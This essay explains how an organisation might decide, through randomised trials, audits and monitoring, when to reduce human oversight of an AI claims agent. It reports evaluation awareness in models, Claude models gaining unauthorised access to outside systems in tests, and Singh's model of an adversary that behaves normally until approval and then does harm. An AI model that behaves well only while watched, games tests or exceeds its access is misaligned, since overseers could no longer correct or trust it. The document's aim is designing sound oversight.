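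**Periodic re-measurement.** An error budget that never renews eventually runs out, and then the insurer can approve nothing more, but renewing the budget allows mistakes to accumulate. At the rate Feng and colleagues used, ten successive windows could contain about two bad approvals. They acknowledge that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. As one possible solution, they suggest that human experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. If a developer updates its agent every three months, two years would cover eight versions, so the insurer would also need to re-measure after any update that substantially changes how the agent decides claims.

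## What if the system behaves differently when it is watched?

Every calculation so far assumes that the cases in a trial resemble the cases that come after it. The insurer measures the increase in the harm rate on this year's claims and relies on that figure next year. The figure can be wrong for three reasons: claims and software change over time, people adapt to lighter checks, and an AI system may act differently when it can tell that someone is watching.

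### Drift in the claims and the safeguards

Suppose lighter review adds 0.02 percentage points of harm on routine claims and 0.5 points on complex ones. If 10% of claims are complex, the overall increase is 0.068 points, which is below the margin of 0.1, so a large enough trial would support lighter review. If a new type of policy later raises the complex share to 25%, the increase becomes 0.14 points, which is above the margin, even though neither the agent nor the reviewers have changed. The insurer can see this shift in its records and recalculate the overall increase, as long as the increase for each type of claim stays the same.

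A fault in the safeguard is harder to notice. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) that guards against chemical and biological misuse. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its past assessment for the worse. Anyone who assumed during those months that the filter worked as measured would have been wrong.

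### Customers who learn that nobody is reading

Lighter checks can also change what people attempt. Suppose a dishonest customer gains G from a false claim that succeeds and loses L if the insurer catches it. The claim is worth trying if the chance of getting caught is below

G / (G + L)

With a gain of $2,000 and a loss of $3,000, that threshold is 40%. Reviewers who read every claim and catch 60% of the false ones deter such customers. Once customers learn that nobody reads certain claims, their chance of getting caught on those is close to zero. If the insurer counts wrongful payments as harmful errors and makes 160 more of them each month, the harm rate rises by 0.16 points.

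A trial that randomises individual claims would miss this, because customers don't know which group their claim is in and so behave the same way in both. In the Philadelphia probation trial, by contrast, people knew how closely officers supervised them, so the arrest counts included any loss of deterrence. The insurer could measure more of this effect by openly reducing oversight across whole regions for a long period, but organised fraudsters might still wait until the change was permanent.

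### Can AI systems recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They compared each model's internal activity when a prompt mentioned a real user and when it mentioned an AI evaluator. Then they checked whether the same difference separated real conversations from benchmark questions. They measured the chance that a random benchmark question looks more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and every model exceeded 0.7 at its best layer. Some of this separation may reflect subject matter, since benchmark questions don't read much like ordinary chats.

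The models rarely put this awareness into words. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers per model to questions from an honesty test. Another AI model detected signs of awareness in 0.17% to 6.1% of them, and most of the signs were weak or ambiguous. The internal measure barely predicted which answers would contain such signs. A developer who searches an agent's written output for remarks about tests could therefore miss most cases in which the agent internally distinguishes a test from real use.

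Awareness of being tested undermines a trial only if it changes the system's behaviour, which it sometimes does. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values skewed their answers. Starting each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all models. Without the note, most models showed little or no clear sign of awareness. An insurer that told its agent about the trial might therefore record less harm than customers would later suffer.

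A test could also overstate the harm a model would do in real work, if the model takes more risks in what it believes is a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Some models that mention a test may not change their behaviour. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues as evidence that a system can voice awareness of a test without changing its physical actions.

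Evaluators nevertheless have reason to distrust their tests. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic publication in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (how reliably it pursues the goals its developer intends). The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

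### A judgement that expires

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible. Part of its confidence came from weeks of public use without a major incident. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's alignment assessment.

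*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the review appeared without redactions.

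The reason for a low rating matters when someone proposes to cut oversight. In the earlier example of bulk cancellations, catastrophes depended on how often the agent made the dangerous mistake and how often oversight missed it. An agent may rarely make the mistake because its capabilities are limited, but that provides no evidence about how often oversight would miss it, which matters once agents can do more.

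Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. At that rate, an agent with one-eighth of the capability needed to cause a catastrophe would reach it in a year, after three doublings. METR's October review appeared about three months after 15 July, the date Anthropic's assessment covered, so most of one doubling period had already passed.

It may also be hard to tell when the judgement no longer holds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Later that month Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities were getting harder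 to measure. An organisation that cuts oversight because its agent can't yet do much harm should therefore set a date, or a level of capability, at which the permission lapses.

### An adversary that waits for approval

Singh calculated how much harm an adversary can cause after an approval if it waits until then to act. The adversary leaves the system alone during the test, so every observation is the same as it would be without an adversary, and starts causing harm once the test is over. Singh compares this to software that made cars behave differently during emissions tests. The adversary could be an outsider who can tamper with the information an agent receives, so the argument applies even if the AI system itself is not deceptive.

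Let p be the harm rate without interference and v the rate with it. Let H be the number of cases that go uninspected after approval, and 1 − γ the chance that the test approves a system with which nobody is interfering. The adversary can then cause an expected

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

additional harmful events. The proof is short. Until approval, the attacked and unattacked systems produce the same observations, so they win approval equally often. After approval, each case adds v − p to the expected harm.

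Suppose the insurer stops all audits after its trial, and interference could raise the harm rate from 0.4% to 1.4%. Over a year of 1.2 million claims, that increase would add 12,000 errors. If an unattacked system has an 80% chance of passing the trial, the expected damage is 9,600 additional errors. A larger trial that raises this chance to 95% also raises the expected damage to 11,400, because the system is more likely to be approved. A stricter margin with the same chance of approval would require more audits and leave the expected damage unchanged.

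The result holds only if the adversary can reproduce normal behaviour exactly, knows when it has received an approval that nobody will withdraw, and keeps its access afterwards.

Singh tested the idea in simulations. In one, robots working together came closer than a set threshold in 34 of 36 episodes after approval, compared with 9 of 40 calibration episodes without interference. The approval test was lenient because it was set to exclude only a failure rate of 88%, but by Singh's formula a stricter test would not have prevented the switch. In a simulated banking task, Singh continued the same 48 test histories with and without an attack. Of the 192 attacked tasks, 96 ended in a security violation, compared with none of the 191 completed unattacked tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, so these rates may not apply to current models.

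Hiding the end of the trial may not be enough. In another experiment, Singh had a language model play the adversary, and its only information about whether inspection was still under way was a signal that was right 80% of the time. The model's average estimate of the chance that inspection had ended was 7% during inspection and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the signal was random. But if all the incomplete runs are counted against this finding, the difference shrinks from 0.67 to 0.28 and its interval includes zero.

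The effective remedy is to keep measuring after approval. Singh proposes counting harmful events and withdrawing approval when the count clearly exceeds a reference rate. The number of harmful events above that rate then grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, even if the adversary knows the rule, whereas without monitoring it can grow in direct proportion to the number of cases. In a live test, monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, with no false alarms in the 48 runs without an attack. Part of the reduction came from stopping the agent, which carried out only about half of the tasks.

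Suppose the insurer's reference rate is 0.5% and auditors check 80 random claims a day, which neither the agent nor an attacker can identify. If interference raised the harm rate to 1.4%, the alarm would come after very roughly 1,500 audited claims, or 19 days. By then, the interference would have caused about 600 additional errors, compared with 12,000 if it continued for a year. A three-month wait for audit results would add another 3,000. An adversary that kept the harm rate at 0.5% might never trigger the alarm and could add 1,200 errors a year, which is exactly what the insurer's margin allows. The alarm would also come too late to prevent a single catastrophe.

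### Is this a reason not to run trials?

Some sceptics would conclude that statistics from observed behaviour can never justify less oversight of a system that might be strategic. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the agent would behave well until oversight fell and then pursue some other goal. If such an agent acts exactly like an honest one during the trial, it is equally likely to pass. By Bayes' rule, a pass then leaves the chance at 1 in 100, however many claims the trial covers. If reducing oversight gave a strategic agent a 1 in 50 chance of causing a disaster each month, the added risk would be 1 in 5,000 a month. That is twice the break-even risk in the earlier cost example, and no trial result could change that estimate.

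Evidence from outside the trial might change the manager's estimate, but it is also weak. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

Defenders of trials start with the harm that people suffer now. The insurer's 400 harmful errors a month are ordinary mistakes, which the agent makes whether or not anyone is watching. Companies are also cutting review without running trials, and refusing to measure the effect protects nobody from a strategic agent. Tired reviewers who miss obvious errors are also unlikely to stop an agent that hides its intentions.

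A trial can also run inside real work, where there is no artificial test to recognise. Suppose the insurer randomly assigns real claims to be reviewed by a person or not, and auditors check the outcomes weeks later. The trial is still valid if the agent can tell which claims a person will review. If it behaves worse on the unreviewed claims, the auditors will find more harm in that group, and that extra harm is an effect of the cut in review.

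To escape detection, the agent would also have to hold back on unreviewed claims until the trial ended. That is harder, because it would have to know about the trial and keep to a plan for months, perhaps across many copies with no shared memory. In Singh's experiments, language models recognised the opportunity to wait but did not carry out the plan consistently, and some forgot that they had already won approval. More capable models will probably make fewer such mistakes.

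The sceptics' calculation is correct, but how much it matters depends on what the agent could do unchecked. If it could only refuse small reimbursements, and a person could later reverse those refusals, there is no disaster to multiply by the 1 in 100, and the ordinary harm rate is a reasonable basis for the decision. If it could cancel treatments in bulk or alter its own monitoring, the ordinary harm rate is a poor measure of the main risk. The insurer can therefore use a trial to decide whether people should read routine small claims, but not whether to remove the checks that guard against sabotage.

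### When AI systems help to write the case

The person who proposes a cut in oversight may rely on evidence that AI systems have prepared. Pistillo and colleagues say that AI agents at frontier companies already generate data and environments for testing other models, and summarise, filter and analyse the findings. People still make the most consequential decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues expect that companies may soon begin to delegate some of these to AI agents, such as decisions to weaken oversight of AI agents.

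Anthropic's *Risk Report* has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Readers can see that contribution and discount it, but they would find it harder to discount an AI system's influence on which test results reached the human authors.

An AI system that audits its own decisions has a conflict of interest, as a company that audits itself does, and this can distort the result even if the system has no preference for less oversight. Suppose the insurer uses one model both to decide claims and to audit them, and the cut in oversight adds 150 harmful errors a month, none of which the model recognises as errors. The audit would record no increase, and the cut would pass the non-inferiority test. The insurer would see the same reassuring confidence interval if the model did prefer less oversight.

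Keeping AI out of the process is often impractical. After finding the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for others. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, far more than its staff could read, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding those four is only a modest check on the method, because a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The search also relied on Claude to look for misconduct by Claude models. An AI agent had also carried out Anthropic's first search, which missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. The company found them only while assembling material to share with METR.

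## How would a sound decision to reduce AI oversight be made?

Researchers have proposed several ways to decide when an AI system can have lighter oversight, and Utah has written one into an agreement with a company. Most of these schemes limit the AI's own errors. The insurer also needs to know how many more customers would be harmed with less oversight than under its present review, so its protocol has to combine parts of these schemes with a randomised trial and independent audits.

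### Letting an agent earn permission

Taneja and Weber sort a coding agent's actions into 33 classes. The operator chooses a tolerable failure rate for each class. The agent may act without approval in that class only after enough consecutive clean approvals to rule out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence. The last column of the table is calculated for an agent that fails exactly as often as the operator tolerates.

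| Kind of action | Tolerable failure rate | Clean approvals in a row | Average approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, tests, reading files | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Ordinary system commands | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Core program code, merging changes | 2% | 149 | 965 |
| Stricter option, no class assigned | 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |
| 13 classes of severe or irreversible action | 0% | Never | – |

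The common rule of ten clean approvals is far too lenient by this standard, but Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their product still uses it for every class that can earn permission.

The 13 classes of action that never qualify include deleting code repositories, reading passwords and running code downloaded from the internet. These actions can't be undone, however clean the agent's record is. In one test, an agent installed 53 add-ons whose instructions included an action of this kind. The agent attempted the action with 23 of them, and the software stopped it every time.

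An exclusion works only if the software detects the excluded action. Taneja and Weber's filter examines one command at a time, and it missed all three test cases in which separate commands downloaded a program, made it executable and ran it. An insurer that excludes bulk cancellations would need to keep a running count of cancellations, because the agent could cancel 5,000 treatments one by one.

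*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes four stages for an agent, from watching people work to acting alone. An agent moves up only if its correction rate is below a threshold and lower than it was three review periods earlier, and a person authorises the promotion. Demotion is automatic when corrections become too frequent. Read literally, the improvement rule would block an agent that had needed no corrections for several periods, because its rate could not fall. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend seeded checks. They leave most thresholds for the user to set, and their small pilot measured the quality of an AI's answers, not the safety of promotions.

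### A guarantee for unread answers

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, offer a stronger statistical guarantee. One AI model answers a question, another scores the answer from 0 to 1, and the first can then revise it. Each candidate rule for releasing answers unread combines a minimum score with a maximum number of attempts. Experts judge a sample of the answers that the rules would release. If they judge R answers released by one rule and find B errors, the test calculates

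p = P(Binomial(R, α) ≤ B)

where α is the highest tolerable error rate. This is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were α, so a small p is evidence that the rule is safe. With α at 5%, one error in 100 answers gives p = 3.7%. That might be convincing for a single rule, but Cho and Sun compare 30, so they demand a much smaller p from each. They then choose the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, people keep reading everything. In their case study, the procedure had at most a 10% chance of choosing a rule whose true error rate exceeded 5%.

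The study tested this method on 8,495 questions about financial reports. With 1,000 judged answers, the chosen rules released answers to an average of 2.5% of new questions without review. With 5,000, they released 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. A simpler rule, which released any answer that scored at least 0.95 five times in a row, would have released 76.9%, but 5.7% of those were wrong. On the hardest questions, 800 judged answers were too few to approve any rule at the 5% tolerance, even though the best rule's error rate was about 1.5%. Software did most of the grading, so the study provides little evidence of how consistently human experts would judge.

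The insurer would need a tolerance much stricter than 5%. Its margin of 0.1 percentage points allows at most 167 errors a month among the 80,000 unread claims, a rate of about 0.21%. Cho and Sun's guarantee also assumes that neither AI model changes after the test and that the organisation decides in advance how many answers to judge.

*Doctor unveils AI governance test for human parity* (Tarre, 2026) describes how Andrew Rochford, an Australian doctor and technology founder, proposes to compare AI with people more directly. Qualified professionals decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, and the organisation calculates one agreement score for each class of decision. If the AI repeatedly diverges from the professionals, people take those decisions back while someone investigates.

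Hiding the AI's answer prevents it from influencing the professionals, but agreement is a crude measure of harm. If two qualified assessors would disagree on 5% of claims anyway, 100 additional harmful errors a month might lower the agreement score only from 95.0% to 94.9%. The score also counts a wrongly delayed reimbursement the same as a wrongly refused operation. In Rochford's method, frequent disagreement between the professionals is still useful because it may mean that the criteria are unclear or that the decision is unsuitable for automation.

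### Utah's staged pilot

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. In one pilot, AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It may not prescribe controlled substances, start new drugs or change a treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review:

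1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no pass mark. Its goal is "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care, but it sets no equivalence margin. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase, but sets no numerical threshold for it.

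Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it was overly cautious 31% of the time.

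The 97% approval rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so second opinions could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they checked the AI's recommendations instead of making their own decisions without seeing them. Even if they had found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients with one renewal each, the true rate of dangerous renewals could have been as high as 1.2%. The state has since started an independent review.

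About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. In analyses that Doctronic provided, disagreements between its AI and clinicians were rated "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so physicians were reviewing every renewal in advance and the phases with lighter review had produced no results.

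The state had also left out people who might have improved the plan. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, partly because nobody had consulted it before the launch. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, but it later formed a working group with the board. In October the state approved an AI that writes first prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). This time it announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

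Utah's pilot has useful safeguards. It excluded dangerous drugs from the start, patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and the state can cancel it at any time. But the pilot doesn't randomly assign patients to AI or ordinary renewal, so it can't show whether AI renewal leaves patients worse off.

### Why repeated checks need wider intervals

The insurer will want to look at results as they arrive. Suppose it checks an ordinary 95% interval every month and approves the cut the first time the interval lies below the margin. A cut exactly as bad as the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing one planned check, but about a 10% chance of passing at least one of ten equally spaced checks, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. If the insurer kept checking forever, the cut would eventually pass.

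A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each time someone might look at the data, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The guarantee rests on the fact that someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20. The sequence rules out a value as soon as bets that would be fair if that value were true have turned $1 into $20. Bets against the true value are fair, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever being ruled out.

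For large samples, one common version replaces the 1.96 in the ordinary interval with

k = √[ (1 + n₀/n) × ln( (1 + n/n₀) / 0.05² ) ]

where n is the number of claims so far in each group. The insurer chooses n₀ in advance, and the interval is most efficient when n is about eight times n₀. With n₀ at 12,500 and 100,000 claims in each group,

k = √[ 1.125 × ln(9 / 0.0025) ] = 3.04

At a harm rate of 0.4% in both groups, the standard error is 0.028 percentage points, so the ordinary interval extends 0.055 points on either side of the estimate. The confidence sequence extends 0.086 points. If the estimated difference stayed at zero, the upper end of the ordinary interval would fall below the 0.1-point margin after about 31,000 claims in each group. The upper end of the confidence sequence would do so after about 74,000.

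The insurer doesn't have to accept this drawback for every check. Checks that can only stop a trial never give a harmful cut an extra chance to pass. The insurer can therefore look for harm every week and still use the ordinary interval once, at the planned end. A confidence sequence is more useful after the cut, when monitoring has no planned end.

### A protocol for the claims example

The following protocol assumes that the monitor's top 20% of claims contains 95% of the agent's harmful errors.

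1. People continue to approve every bulk cancellation, every refusal of urgent treatment and every change to the agent's permissions or monitoring. These cases join the flagged 20% whatever score the monitor gives them. A simple program counts individual cancellations and requires approval for any beyond the twentieth in a day.
2. Before the trial, the insurer confirms that its review works. The earlier comparison with unreviewed claims put the oversight effect between 0.5 and 0.7 points. If the reviewers' logs show 100 or more catches a month outside the top 20%, the insurer drops the proposal.
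3. Harm may rise by at most 0.1 points and by at most 25%, and the overall harm rate may never exceed 0.5%. Policyholders' representatives agree to these limits before anyone sees results. Since only the 80,000 unflagged claims lose their review, 100 more errors a month means a margin of 0.125 points for those claims.
4. For three months, a computer randomly selects 10,000 unflagged claims a month. People read half of them and leave the other half unread. Every other claim keeps full review, and nobody tells the agent about the trial.
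5. Three months after each decision, auditors establish whether it caused harm. They report to the board, do not know whether anyone reviewed the claim, and do not rely on the model that decided it.
6. The insurer seeds 100 errors a month among the claims that people read, including some bulk orders, and withdraws any that reviewers miss.
7. Auditors look at the available results every week. They pause the trial if the estimated rise exceeds the margin once at least 10 errors have come to light, or after any serious harm that review would probably have prevented.
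8. The cut can pass only at the planned end, when all 30,000 audits are complete. The upper end of the 95% interval must be below 0.125 points.
9. If the cut passes, the insurer stops reading 10% of unflagged claims for one quarter, half of them for the next, and then all but the retained sample.
10. A random 2% of all claims keep full review permanently. Auditors compare them with an equal number of other claims.
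11. Any trigger in the list below restores full review without a new trial or a vote.
12. The permission expires after a year, or sooner if the developer changes the model or the insurer changes the monitor.
13. The head of claims proposes the cut, the head of audit confirms the data, and a senior medical officer whose budget does not benefit makes the decision. All three must sign to reduce review. Any one of them can restore it.

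The audits cost $1.5 million, nearly four months of the saving. If the assumption about the monitor is right, auditors should find about 9 harmful errors among the 15,000 unread claims and 4 among the 15,000 read ones. If they find 4 among the read claims, the cut would pass under the approximate formula with up to 14 among the unread ones. Because these counts are so small, the insurer should choose a more exact method before the trial and confirm that 15,000 claims in each group are still enough.

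The signatures matter because passing the statistical test does not settle who is responsible for the remaining harm. Tarre quotes Rochford, who reports that the Chief Justice of New South Wales has called it extremely doubtful that directors keep their legal protections if they rely on an AI's recommendation without reasoning for themselves. The medical officer should therefore write down why the expected harm is acceptable.

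### What a 2% sample can detect

A 2% retained sample contains 2,000 claims a month, or 24,000 a year. About 1,600 of the 2,000 are unflagged claims that nobody would otherwise read. The table shows how large the true rise in the overall harm rate must be for the insurer to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

| Comparison | Audits a month | Rise detectable in a month | Rise detectable in a year |
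|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 retained claims and 2,000 others | 4,000 | 0.78 points | 0.18 points |
| 2,000 retained claims and all 98,000 others | 100,000 | 0.40 points | 0.12 points |
| 1,600 retained unflagged claims and 1,600 others | 3,200 | 0.43 points | 0.06 points |

Over one month, the simple comparison in the top row would have almost a 40% chance of missing even a complete loss of review, which adds 0.6 points. Auditing all the other claims would help little, because the retained sample would still be small. The comparison of unflagged claims is much better over a year, since it leaves out the errors among flagged claims that have nothing to do with the cut. Its figures are rough because they depend on small counts. If the insurer checked monthly with a confidence sequence, the detectable rise after a year would be about 0.09 points. The seeded errors cover a decline in how well reviewers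 check flagged claims, which this comparison leaves out.

The insurer restores full review if any of these things happens:

- An action that requires human approval goes ahead without it.
- Over six months, auditors find at least 12 more harmful errors among 9,600 unread claims than among 9,600 retained ones.
- Reviewers catch fewer than half of the 300 errors seeded in a quarter.
- The overall harm rate exceeds 0.5%, according to a confidence sequence.
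- Audits fall more than a month behind schedule.

The 12 errors in the second trigger correspond to the full margin. In any six-month period, this trigger would have less than a 1% chance of going off if the cut remained as harmless as expected, and about a 99% chance if errors rose by twice the margin. But after six months of claims and three more of waiting for outcomes, that rise would already have caused about 1,800 additional errors, so the insurer also needs faster warnings, such as a weekly count of refusals that customers successfully appeal.

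If the insurer has too few reviewers left to restore full review immediately, the agent must stop deciding the affected claims until enough reviewers are available, even if customers wait longer.

### When the agent changes

Expiry at every update could make the cut unprofitable. The cut saves $400,000 a month, but the continuing audits cost $160,000 and reading the retained unflagged claims costs $8,000. That leaves $232,000 a month, and at that rate the insurer needs about six and a half months to recover the $1.5 million it spent on the trial. The trial also takes six months, so the insurer would lose money unless it kept the same version for more than a year. A developer that updates every three months would replace the agent before the first trial ended.

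Minor updates can be tested more cheaply. The agent's decision is final on unread claims, so two versions can differ in harm only where they decide differently. The insurer could run the old and new versions on a month's 80,000 unflagged claims and have auditors judge only the disagreements. If the versions disagreed on 2% of claims, that would take 1,600 audits and cost $80,000. Each new version should be compared with the one that passed the full trial, because small losses could otherwise add up across updates.

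This shortcut would not show whether the monitor still ranks the new version's errors correctly, or how that version behaves when its decisions take effect. After a major update, the insurer would have to restore full review and repeat the trial. Utah's three-phase plan has no rule for restarting after an update, although Doctronic proposes to use clinical outcomes to train its AI further.

### Duties that no test result can waive

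The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use. Under Article 14, which Langer and colleagues reprint, the oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context, but a person does not generally have to approve each decision. A good trial could therefore help justify having people review fewer decisions.

A trial could not justify removing oversight altogether, because the Act requires the people responsible to be able to override and stop the system, understand its limits, and watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much. For AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though police, migration, border control and asylum uses may be exempt. Even a trial showing that one person did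 as well as two would not remove this duty.

Companies that use a high-risk system must also follow the provider's instructions. If the provider specifies that a person must check every refusal, the insurer can't drop that check even if its own trial went well. Clear standards are lacking, however, and Langer and colleagues warn that without them, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant.

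Whether and when these duties apply depends on the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but does not name private claims handling. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, so the insurer needs to check which date is in force.

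Other laws may matter more for insurance claims. The EU's data protection law lets companies fully automate decisions with serious effects only in limited circumstances, and the person affected can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. California requires a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer there would have to add all such denials to its excluded actions, however few errors its agent made.

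Only a legislature or an authorized regulator can relax duties like these. Utah waived specific rules for Doctronic for 12 months in a written agreement that preserves injured patients' right to sue.
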